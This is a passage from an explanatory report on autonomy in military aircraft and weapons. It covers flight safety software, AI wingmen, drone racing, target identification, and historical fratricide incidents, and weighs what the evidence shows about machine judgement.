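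Safety trips take control away all at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot rather than an AI. Their software mixes the pilot's command with that of a safe backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

λ = e^(−βh) when h is above 0, and 1 otherwise

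Here h is roughly how much margin would remain if the jet started the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the software steps in. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and all of it at 0. The researchers had the pilot try to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software kept the jet between them. A simpler version capped the pull at 4 g, and the jet exceeded the cap by only a fraction of a g. The method passed all 14 tests.

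The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the best-known coded protection on fighters. It compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) recounts a flight in which an instructor was shouting over the radio for another pilot to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the jet out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

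*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It checks only whether the jet is about to hit the ground, and it has one response, which it delays until after a pilot would normally have acted. An engineer can read the rule and work out what the system will do. A dogfighting agent chooses among a vast range of movements many times a second, and nobody can work out its reasons by inspecting its network. Auto GCAS saves lives without general intelligence, but this is little evidence about whether dogfighting requires it, because the task of Auto GCAS is much narrower.

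### VENOM

There is only one X-62A. Under a programme called VENOM, the Air Force and DARPA are converting several standard F-16s to carry AI agents. The converted jets first flew in June 2026 to check that everything worked, and an agent controlled one in flight in July, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026).

The conversion kit adds hardware, software and instruments that connect an agent to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, including its sensors, without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to watch the agent and, according to DARPA, can change between human and AI control with one switch. The link to the sensors may matter most, because it could let engineers test agents on the imperfect data that the X-62A flights left out. DARPA's July announcement describes an agent controlling the aircraft but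 not winning a fight, so VENOM does not yet add to the evidence on combat skill.

### Drone racing, where the results are public

Drone racing is a smaller test of the same gap, and its results are public. The drones fly through a series of gates. Human racers steer by video from an onboard camera, while the AI drones carry their own cameras and computers. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's own drone and an earlier one, Swift, which in 2022 became the first to beat champion pilots head to head. *On Your Own* (2025) reports on a third drone, and ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, covers the January 2026 races.

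| Races | AI drone's sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swift against champions, 2022 | Stereo camera, front camera, motion sensors | Swift won several heats and set the fastest time |
| *On Your Own*, 2025 | Stereo camera | Beat professionals in an arena with measuring equipment; competitive with a champion in one without it |
| MonoRace, Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | One camera, motion sensors | MonoRace won the knockout against three champions |
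| TII Racing against MinChan Kim, Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | One camera, motion sensors | Kim won 5-4 |

The measuring equipment records exactly where a drone is, which lets engineers correct its vision and control between flights. Swift's developers used such data to train part of its vision system. The organisers in Abu Dhabi banned the equipment, so MonoRace's team had to correct the drone's estimates using only its own recordings and the known shape of the gates.

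MonoRace's wins were less clear-cut than they appear in the table. The course was two laps of 11 gates. The drone won its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent finished. In the final, neither MonoRace nor the human pilot, Yuki, recorded a time, but Bahnam and colleagues count it as a win for the drone. Yuki and another champion, Killian, took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds in the races they finished, so the drone was clearly faster when it stayed in the air. In January 2026, the TII Racing drone set the fastest lap of the event, then hit a gate in the deciding race against Kim.

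MonoRace's racing controller completed five of seven flights, and its team traced both crashes to the same fault. The drone's propellers could push it at 7 g, and the extra vibration took its accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, past its 16 g limit. The drone then lost track of its position, typically in the split-S, where it flies through an upper gate and dives straight back through the one below. After the team changed the software to ignore the accelerometer when it hit its limit and use a physics model instead, the controller finished all three of its remaining flights.

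A loose camera cable caused two more crashes. It corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted. In the worst case it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. In a separate race among four AI drones, MonoRace crashed into a drone it was lapping because it could not detect other drones.

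All of these crashes involved sensing or vision rather than control. MonoRace's simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not model errors in vision. Guido de Croon, one of MonoRace's developers, told Live Science for *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that it was trained in a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator". The control network simply received an estimate of the drone's position and movement. Randomised training made that network robust. On its fastest lap, the drone kept flying even though the forces on it at times exceeded the 30% variation used in simulation tests.

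The interceptor drone's controller also worked when it moved from simulation to real flight, and its developers could not rule out the target-finding system as the cause of its early failures. The X-62A's agents received the opponent's data, so they faced only the easier part of that move. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about a fight in which the jet must find the enemy itself.

### What the repairs show

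People repaired all of these systems repeatedly. These repairs may show a lack of flexibility, because each one addressed a difference from training that the system could not handle alone. Pilots noticed that Shield AI's agents were closing too fast, and engineers changed the training, because the agents did not work out the problem themselves from a few flights. Bahnam and colleagues concede that people adapt to gates of a new shape without practice, while MonoRace relies on rectangular ones.

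The other reading is that engineers can supply the flexibility. Lockheed Martin's engineers corrected Have Remy's code and reloaded it within hours, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), and MonoRace's team fixed the accelerometer fault during a competition. The repaired systems then did the job without general intelligence.

The figure of 100,000 changed lines is poor evidence for either reading, though it seems to favour the first. Johns Hopkins APL says that the changes between flights covered the agents, the test points, the network and the jet's control laws, so many of them had nothing to do with an agent's mistakes. New aircraft with human pilots also need a great deal of software work during testing.

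The crashes and repairs suggest that each reading is right about a different kind of change. Domain randomisation makes the machine flexible before take-off, but only for quantities engineers thought to vary, such as drag or motor strength. MonoRace handled those changes well, even beyond the expected range. It could not handle changes its makers had left out, such as an accelerometer at its limit or another drone on the track, until people stepped in.

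Repairs between flights work best when the differences between simulation and reality don't change. A simulator's error about drag will be the same tomorrow, so a correction made tonight will still work, and a crash during testing means losing a drone or a few hours. But an enemy pilot who has seen the correction can fly differently the next day, and the engineers may find out only when their aircraft fails to return.

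## Carrying out a mission under orders

The AI agents on the X-62A only had to fight one opponent at a time. A pilot on a mission has more to think about. The pilots of two fighters protecting a group of bombers, for example, must find the enemy early, keep track of several friendly aircraft and save enough fuel to get home. They also have to decide how many missiles to fire at the first enemy group in case a second one turns up, and a controller may send them somewhere else halfway through. A pilot could win every fight and still fail the mission by chasing a beaten opponent while other fighters reach the bombers.

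### How a BVR engagement unfolds

Much of the fighting on such a mission happens beyond visual range (BVR). A typical engagement goes roughly like this:

1. The fighters' radar, or a controller in a radar aircraft, picks up distant contacts. The pilots try to work out how many aircraft there are, what type they are and whose side they are on.
2. The leader divides up the targets so that two pilots don't fire at the same one.
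3. The fighters climb and speed up, because a missile goes further if it starts high and fast.
4. They fire. With many radar-guided missiles, the launching aircraft must keep tracking the target and sending updates until the missile's own radar can find it.
5. They turn away in case the enemy has fired too, then decide whether to go back.

The fourth step involves a gamble. Suppose two fighters are 60 kilometres apart, flying straight at each other at 300 m/s, and one fires a missile that averages 1,000 m/s and has a range of 60 kilometres. If the target keeps coming, it and the missile approach each other at 1,300 m/s and meet after the missile has flown 46 kilometres. If the target immediately turns and flies away, the missile gains on it at only 700 m/s and would have to fly 86 kilometres to catch it, so it falls short. Whether the missile can reach the target depends on what the other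 pilot does next, which depends on whether that pilot has noticed the missile.

The shooter could wait half a minute, until the jets are within 42 kilometres of each other. At that range, this missile catches the target even if the target runs immediately. But if the enemy carries the same missile, the shooter could not escape either. Real missiles slow down once their fuel is gone and real jets take time to turn, so the actual distances are different, but pilots face the same choice.

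Attacking even an opponent that flies straight and never shoots back takes some planning. *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (Jones, Tambe and colleagues, 1993) describes such an exercise for navy pilots, who attack first with a long-range missile, then a medium-range one and then a short-range one. The pilot has to assume that each missile will miss and use the time it is in the air to prepare the next shot. The fighter therefore keeps some distance to one side instead of flying straight at the target, which leaves it room to turn in behind for the last shot. Against an aggressive opponent, every move also has to keep the fighter alive, and a slight radar advantage for either plane changes what the pilot should do.

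### Why hidden information matters

The programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials knew exactly where the opponent was. In a BVR fight, a program has to estimate the situation from incomplete evidence, so the Markov decision process needs two more parts. One is a set of observations, such as the contacts on a radar screen, and the other is the probability of each observation in each state. The program then keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state it might be in, and updates it after each observation:

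new belief in a state = (chance of the observation in that state × old belief) / (the sum of the same product over all states)

Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 70% chance that two enemy aircraft are coming and a 30% chance that four are. The radar shows two contacts. Two aircraft would show up as two contacts 90% of the time, and four would do so 50% of the time, because they might be flying in pairs too close together for the radar to separate. The chance of four therefore drops from 30% to (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7), or about 19%.

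The 50% is a guess that depends on how often the enemy flies in tight pairs. If the true figure is 90%, the pilot has learned nothing from the radar, and the chance of four aircraft is still 30%.

Hidden information alone doesn't make a task open. Programs have beaten professional poker players without seeing their cards, because everyone knows which 52 cards are in the deck. In air combat, nobody has a full list of what might be hidden, which makes a beyond-visual-range (BVR) fight less bounded than a dogfight. In a large simulated exercise in 1994, missile batteries shot down simulated pilots whose developers didn't know the batteries existed.

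DARPA's AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements) programme aims to produce software that can fight BVR missions with several aircraft. It is developing fast models of aircraft, sensors and weapons that also estimate their own error, and software that uses these models to choose tactics as the situation changes. A program with such a model can treat a weak radar contact with caution, but it has no estimate for a weapon the model leaves out. The VENOM F-16s may show how well the approach works with real sensor data. Hidden information is a large part of the fog of war, where combat AI still faces "many hard questions", according to AIR's manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani.

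### TacAir-Soar

In the 1990s, a program called TacAir-Soar carried out whole air missions in simulation. DARPA wanted military exercises with thousands of simulated vehicles, but the simulated forces of the time could do little more than follow a route or attack an objective, and a human controller had to guide them from one task to the next. To replace the controllers, researchers at three American universities began developing TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot, in 1992. They built it on Soar, a general framework for AI programs that its inventors also proposed as a theory of how people think.

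TacAir-Soar was a rule-based system. Some rules interpreted the situation, for instance by classifying an unknown radar contact as a threat, and others proposed actions. The program repeated a short cycle of proposing actions, choosing one, and carrying it out.

When an action was too large to carry out directly, the program made it a goal and looked for smaller actions that would achieve it. A pilot protecting a ship might have this chain of goals:

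- protect the ship
- intercept the approaching aircraft
- attack it with a medium-range missile
- reach a position from which the missile can hit
- turn to a new heading

All of these goals stayed active at once, so the program could respond to a change at whichever level of the plan it affected. If the aircraft lost height, the program pulled back on the stick and kept the same tactics. If the enemy turned, the program might choose a different attack, which then determined the new headings.

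Jones and colleagues argued that a fixed set of tactical rules does badly in unexpected situations. A rule might tell the fighter to move a certain distance to one side at a certain stage, which works only if everything else goes to plan. They also gave the program the reason for the move, which is that the fighter needs room to turn in behind the target. A fighter that missed its chance for a medium-range shot could then get back into position for a short-range one without a special rule for that case. The reasons made the program more flexible, but people still had to supply each one.

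By the late 1990s, TacAir-Soar had more than 5,000 hand-written rules. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. It flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a training exercise that ran for 48 hours without a break. The article describes the innovation as mainly a matter of scale and integration, since each ability was fairly ordinary on its own.

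The program accepted new orders in flight, at first as text over a simulated radio and later also as speech, which other software turned into text. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* (Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison) describes a 1998 demonstration in which a TacAir-Soar aircraft flew as wingman to a human in an F-16 simulator. New pilots could lead it into combat after about five minutes' practice with the vocabulary. It couldn't understand arbitrary instructions, but this was less of a limitation because military pilots already use a small set of standard phrases on the radio.

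The first pilot to lead the wingman was careless with the phrases, and it drifted out of sight. When the pilot told it to turn to heading 270, it asked for an authentication code and stayed on course until it had one, then turned and rejoined. This was correct under the procedures for that exercise, but a human wingman would probably have recognised the leader's voice.

The program also took part in a week of training for real fighter pilots in July 1998. Its aircraft bombed enemy airfields and attacked air defences, while pilots in simulators flew in the same formations. For the first two days, the program shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues see this as a sign of its flexibility, but also say it was bad for the mission, because the aircraft were chasing fighters instead of bombing their targets. By the end of the week, the trainees did their part well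 enough that the bombers almost always got through.

It is hard to say whether the program judged badly in those first two days. A bomber whose escorts fail may have to fight to survive, and a human might have done the same. But the episode shows that kills are a poor measure of mission success, so they don't reliably indicate whether a program that wins duels can carry out a mission.

The program could judge poor visibility, and in another 1998 demonstration it called off two attacks on an airfield during a simulated dust storm. Perceiving its surroundings was easier for it than for a pilot, because the simulator supplied its height and radar contacts as numbers and it never had to recognise anything in an image. It could dodge missiles by manoeuvring but had no decoys or jamming.

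### Moving from fighters to helicopters

The same research effort produced RWA-Soar, which flew simulated helicopters. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997) describes a company of eight attack helicopters with a program for each pilot and another for the commander. A person wrote the orders for the whole battalion in the military's standard format. The commander program read them, planned a short route that kept the helicopters hidden, and sent each pilot its own orders. Scouts flew ahead to check the firing positions. Then the others came forward, popped up from behind a hill to fire, dropped out of sight and moved sideways before popping up again.

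*Flexible Group Behavior* (Hill, Gratch and Rosenbloom, 2000) reports that the first simulated helicopters, which used the fighter pilots' design, had very visible breakdowns in coordination because helicopter missions need much more teamwork. The researchers added 251 general rules about teamwork, such as when to tell the others that a goal has become impossible. Another team of simulated helicopters, which carried marines ashore, could use the same rules.

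The pilots still couldn't tell when their orders no longer made sense. They reacted to events and had no description of the rest of the plan, so they couldn't recognize when news had ruined it. The researchers gave this job to the commander, which recorded the assumption behind each choice. For example, it might send the company in a column, which is fast, on the assumption that there was no enemy on the route. If a report of enemy vehicles contradicted that assumption, the commander could switch to a slower, safer formation.

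Later, one commander program did nothing when it had information that a neighbouring company was flying straight towards a newly spotted enemy unit. It could not reason about another group's plans, so the danger to that company did not affect its own plans. The researchers fixed this too, by having commander programs model what other units were trying to do.

The later Helo-Soar program had a smaller task, flying as wingman to a human in an army helicopter simulator. *An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft* (Jones, Wallace and Wessling, 2004) explains that a wingman has to pursue the team's attack and stay with its leader at the same time, so the program let several goals compete to determine its next action. The paper describes early work and gives no results for how well the program flew.

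| | TacAir-Soar | RWA-Soar | Helo-Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Fixed-wing | Helicopters | Army helicopters |
| Job | Most US fixed-wing missions | Missions by a whole company | Wingman to a human pilot |
| Source of orders | Radio messages, later speech | Orders in a standard format | Speech in a restricted grammar |
| Main weakness | Understood only a set range of orders | Coordination and outdated orders | No published results by 2004 |

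TacAir-Soar is the best early evidence that a program can have breadth without general intelligence. It could patrol, escort, bomb and fly reconnaissance, far more than Heron's dogfighting agent could do, but it could only fly the kinds of missions people had written rules for. The helicopter work took about ten work-years, even though the team reused much of the earlier software. A human fighter pilot would also need retraining to fly helicopters, but would know to warn friendly forces about an ambush without being taught.

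The programs got as far as they did partly because armed forces had already written down much of the necessary knowledge. Standard orders and fixed radio phrases are meant to help tired strangers work together, but they also make parts of an open task nearly bounded. These conventions covered less of what Hill and colleagues call common sense, meaning ideas about space, terrain and teamwork that are in no manual. The developers had to keep refining this knowledge as they found differences between the programs' behaviour and a person's.

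### Uncrewed wingmen in 2025 and 2026

TacAir-Soar demonstrated an arrangement in a simulator in which a person leads and a program follows, and air forces are now testing it on real jets. The US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by 2032.

In December 2025, the US Navy tested autonomy software on two BQM-177A jet drones, which it normally uses as practice targets. Shield AI (2026) lists the BQM-177 among the aircraft that have carried its Hivemind software. In February 2026, an F-22 pilot sent an MQ-20 on patrols and simulated engagements, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force*. The MQ-20 is a jet drone that its maker, General Atomics, uses as a stand-in for CCA. The pilot had used a tablet in an earlier test, and a General Atomics vice president admitted that using one while flying a fighter and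 operating its weapons is very hard.

Shield AI's software first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports the company's statement that the test included handling mid-mission updates. The October flight with an F-22 went further, because the orders came from another aircraft in the air. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks the jet performed, or whose software it used. Shield AI later said that the software was Hivemind (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*).

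Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that on 26 October several collaborative combat aircraft flew in formation and practised beyond-visual-range tactics against air targets, a first for the programme. Shield AI also announced the flight but, according to UA.News, did not say how many aircraft took part or which models.

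| Test | Person's decisions | Software's decisions | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 and MQ-20, February 2026 | When to patrol and engage, changes of route | How to fly the orders, using the drone's own sensors | General Atomics |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Broad orders to one jet | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks that carried out the orders | US Air Force |
| Several CCAs, 26 October 2026 | Not stated | Formation flying and joint BVR tactics | Shield AI |

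Both CCA types have also fired weapons. Stassis reports that the YFQ-44A struck a simulated target in July 2026. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that the other type, General Atomics' YFQ-42, launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in November, after flights with inert weapons that tested, among other things, how precisely it carried out an operator's commands. Neither report credits the software with deciding to fire, and Shield AI's stated policy for a different aircraft, a one-way attack drone, is that people make the strike decisions.

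These tests are good evidence that software can turn a short order into flying, on a real jet and with a pilot in another aircraft, but they are weak evidence of how well it fights. Nobody has published a score, any opponents the reports mention were simulated, and companies that hope to sell the software wrote much of the public record. A larger test is due in December 2026, when both types are to join Emerald Flag. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes the exercise as a new chance to see how CCAs work with crewed aircraft.

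### Broad judgement in one cockpit

Under the Air Force's arrangement, the pilot of the crewed aircraft makes the broad judgements and the uncrewed aircraft supplies the narrow skill. If this works, the formation can fight well even though only the pilot has general intelligence, which would support the organisational reading of "requires".

How much judgement stays with the pilot depends on the orders. "Turn to heading 270" leaves the machine almost nothing to decide. "Patrol this area" leaves it more, and "keep enemy fighters away from the bombers" leaves it to decide which fighters matter and when to stop chasing them. Narrow orders take up the pilot's attention, so a pilot with several CCAs will want to give broad ones. The Air Force calls the orders in the October test "high-level" but has not published any of them, so it is hard to tell how broad they were.

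TacAir-Soar carried out broad orders using written rules, so a machine doesn't need general intelligence to interpret an order whose meaning doctrine has already fixed. Noticing that an order no longer suits the situation is harder. Suppose a CCA flies 50 kilometres ahead with orders to attack a group of fighters, and its sensors show that group turning for home while another heads for the bombers. The pilot behind may not know about the second group. If so, the pilot can't use their better judgement unless the software treats the new group as worth reporting.

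Hill and colleagues' commander program suggests a partial answer. The pilot's order could include its assumptions, such as "the northern group is the only threat", and the software could call the pilot when one of them failed. This narrow ability would probably be useful, but it would catch only failures of the assumptions that somebody had thought to list.

The arrangement also doesn't show that the pilot's judgement was needed. A better test would be to fly the same missions twice, once with a pilot giving orders throughout and once with a pilot who stays silent after take-off. If the silent flights went just as well, the pilot was there for trust or accountability. If they went much worse, further tests would have to establish whether the CCA lacked general intelligence or only information that the F-22 had. No public account describes such a comparison.

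### When the link is jammed

An enemy can force something like the silent flight by jamming the radio. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and lost communications among the things the Air Force still has to test with these aircraft. Shield AI says its software lets groups of drones work together where communications are limited, but its announcement gives no test results for this.

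Broad orders help a little here because a short order takes far less data than steering a drone by live video. The sender can repeat it many times or spread it across frequencies until one copy gets through. The teamwork rules in RWA-Soar also took into account whether a message was worth sending, since a helicopter crew might be keeping radio silence. CCAs flying close together might keep their links to each other after losing contact with the pilot. They could then stay in formation and share targets, but none of them would have the pilot's understanding of the mission.

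If no messages get through to the aircraft, the simplest rule is to fly home. This rule is safe and easy to write, but it lets the enemy take the aircraft out of the fight by jamming its communications. Another rule is to keep carrying out the last order, which becomes riskier with time. If something important changes at random once every ten minutes on average, the chance that an order still fits the situation after t minutes is e^(−t/10), or 61% after five minutes and 14% after twenty.

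Engineers could combine the two rules so that the jet finishes any attack it has begun, or continues for a few minutes if it hasn't begun one, and then leaves. This might be the wrong choice when the jet is escorting bombers, because the jamming probably means that an attack is coming, which is when the bombers most need the escort. Commanders could order the jet to stay, but it would then have to decide for itself which contacts threaten the bombers and when its fuel and missiles are too low for it to be useful.

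Human wingmen lose radio contact too, and pilots agree before take-off what to do if that happens. The agreement can be short because each pilot can fill the gaps by working out what the leader would want. For an uncrewed jet, people have to decide more in advance, including how long to wait for bombers that are late and may have turned back.

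## Identifying targets and deciding whether to fire

An uncrewed jet that has lost its radio link and meets an unknown aircraft has to identify that aircraft before it can sensibly shoot. Armed forces use the word "engage" for everything from noticing a target to firing at it, which covers four separate tasks.

- Detection means noticing that something is there, such as a warm shape moving along the road.
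- Classification means working out what kind of thing it is. The shape is a pickup truck with a long tube in the back.
- Identification means telling friend from foe or civilian. The tube may be an enemy rocket launcher or a plumber's drainpipe.
- Judgement means deciding whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile. The truck may be passing a school, or it may be about to lead the drone to a whole store of rockets.

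### Which of these tasks are bounded

Detection is close to a bounded task. A program reports an object whenever the signal from its sensor rises above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faint objects but also causes more false alarms from birds and waves. People can choose the threshold in advance, once they have decided whether missed objects or false alarms are worse.

Classifying targets is a bounded problem if designers can list the kinds of object that matter and collect enough pictures of each, covering the angles, distances and weather in which the system will operate. An enemy will try to make those pictures useless by covering vehicles with netting or mud, or by setting out inflatable tanks.

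Identifying targets is a narrow, well-defined task mainly when friendly forces help to identify themselves. Many aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is poor evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the aircraft may be civilian and lack the military codes. Few people or vehicles on the ground carry anything similar. Appearance is often ambiguous, since Russia and Ukraine fly some of the same types of fighter, and a man with a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding sheep. The law also forbids attacking an enemy soldier who is surrendering, so recognising the uniform isn't enough.

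Judgement is the most open task, because almost anything can bear on it, including a ceasefire that starts in an hour.

### Weapons that have long found their own targets

In 1943, both German and American forces began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a vessel's propellers. A simple homing torpedo compares the noise on its two sides and turns towards the louder side. The American Shrike missile of the 1960s flew towards the transmissions of an enemy radar. Wood and colleagues give later examples, including the Brimstone anti-tank missile and a long-range anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel in a group.

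These weapons need very little intelligence because they home in on a signal that the target emits. A Shrike could hit a radar truck without being able to recognise trucks, since few other things on a battlefield emit radar signals.

Guns that defend ships against missiles automate more of the engagement. The US Navy has used one, Phalanx, since 1980. If a crew's radar first detects a missile 5 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, they have less than 17 seconds to respond, which leaves hardly any time for discussion. Phalanx's own radar and computer check whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is in the right range and whether its course could bring it into the ship. If the object passes these tests, the gun can track it and fire by itself. Phalanx does not use IFF.

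This works at sea partly because there is little else in the air near a warship that the gun could hit by mistake, and almost nothing harmless behaves like a missile skimming the waves towards a ship. The captain also chooses the mode, and can let the gun fire automatically during a missile attack but require permission when a friendly helicopter is about to land. By switching to automatic, the captain has judged that anything that passes the tests is worth shooting down, because the ship may otherwise be lost.

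When the sky is more crowded, the same gun can make mistakes that a sailor would probably avoid. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of strips that reflect radar, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

### Machine vision in Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's drones operate over cluttered land rather than empty sea. Most of the small ones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The link to the pilot often fails just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill.

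Guidance software takes over for this last stretch. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, compares it to an aircraft's autopilot. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and confirms it. The software then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers towards it, even without a link to the pilot. Simple versions follow an area of contrast, such as a dark vehicle on pale ground, and need no trained model. More advanced versions use trained models to tell kinds of object apart, which helps the drone stay with its target in cluttered surroundings.

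The pilot therefore identifies the target and judges whether to fire, and usually detects and classifies the target as well. This may be changing. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites reports that Russia was testing drones in groups of two to six that selected targets without an operator authorising the strike. It was unclear how well the drones worked.

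The best-known estimates of how much the guidance software helps come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Christian Science Monitor repeats an estimate that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* quotes the head of The Fourth Law, a company that makes the software. The only trial that tested several systems together is reported in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from September 2026.

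| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% hit | 70–80% hit | Interviews with Ukrainian units and companies |
| Official in The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Official's estimate, and a prediction for AI |
| Maker in UNITED24 Media | Not given | 2–4 times as effective | Company's own claim |
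| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Not tested | 6 of 7 makers hit at least twice in three attempts | Common trial |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the pilot. Software that hits 75% of the time is five times as accurate as a pilot who hits 15% of the time, but less than twice as accurate as one who hits 40%. Some of the people CSIS interviewed also worked for companies that sell drones or guidance.

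In the ministry's trial, each drone flew 2 kilometres, locked on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and had to hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Three attempts are too few to measure one maker's hit rate, since software that hits half the time would pass the test half the time. But if all seven systems were that poor, six or more would pass only about 6% of the time, so most of them were probably better. The trial did not compare the systems with pilots flying without guidance.

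The test does suggest progress. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War, and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and the drones had trouble following moving ones. Sixteen months later, drones from six makers passed a test that required them to do both, although they were larger than many FPV drones. The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026. The increase is in the number of hits, so it could have happened because units had more of the drones.

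All these figures measure whether a drone reached its target, which in most cases a person had already chosen, so they are evidence of how well drones steer but only weak evidence of how well they identify targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are under camouflage. His company leaves the command to strike with the operator to protect civilians.

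Better cameras would help with camouflage but not with every kind of mistake. One Ukrainian system that CSIS describes can recognise infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. But soldiers also travel in minivans, so an operator can't tell from the label "minivan" who is inside.

### Mistakes by machines and mistakes by people

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down. All 290 people on board died.

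The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show it climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code. But members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The equipment made this easier, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and operators had to read it from smaller displays.

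On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery of the American Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because of how it was flying. British investigators found that the criteria for that class were too broad, covering many kinds of missile rather than only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had probably failed too.

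People contributed as well. The battery had no working link to its headquarters, which might have recognised the jet. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

Conditions over Iraq were also very different from those around a ship at sea. According to a panel of Pentagon advisers, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With about 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

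Humr, Canan and Demir (2025), in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, group the Vincennes and Patriot cases as examples of people misinterpreting automated information and trusting it too much. That description fits the Patriot crew fairly well, but the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the machine more. They had general intelligence and used context, but the context misled them because a warship in a gunfight has good reason to expect an air attack.

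A targeting program can be wrong while reporting high confidence, as happened in a US Air Force experiment. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) gives Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson's account. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

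Someone who relied on that confidence would expect ten mistakes in every 100 answers but get 75. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, explained that such failures occur when too many of the training pictures show the target from one viewpoint. Armed forces find this hard to fix because they may have many satellite pictures of a foreign missile but very few from other angles.

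Later systems have had similar trouble. Maven is a US targeting platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to performance in late 2026.

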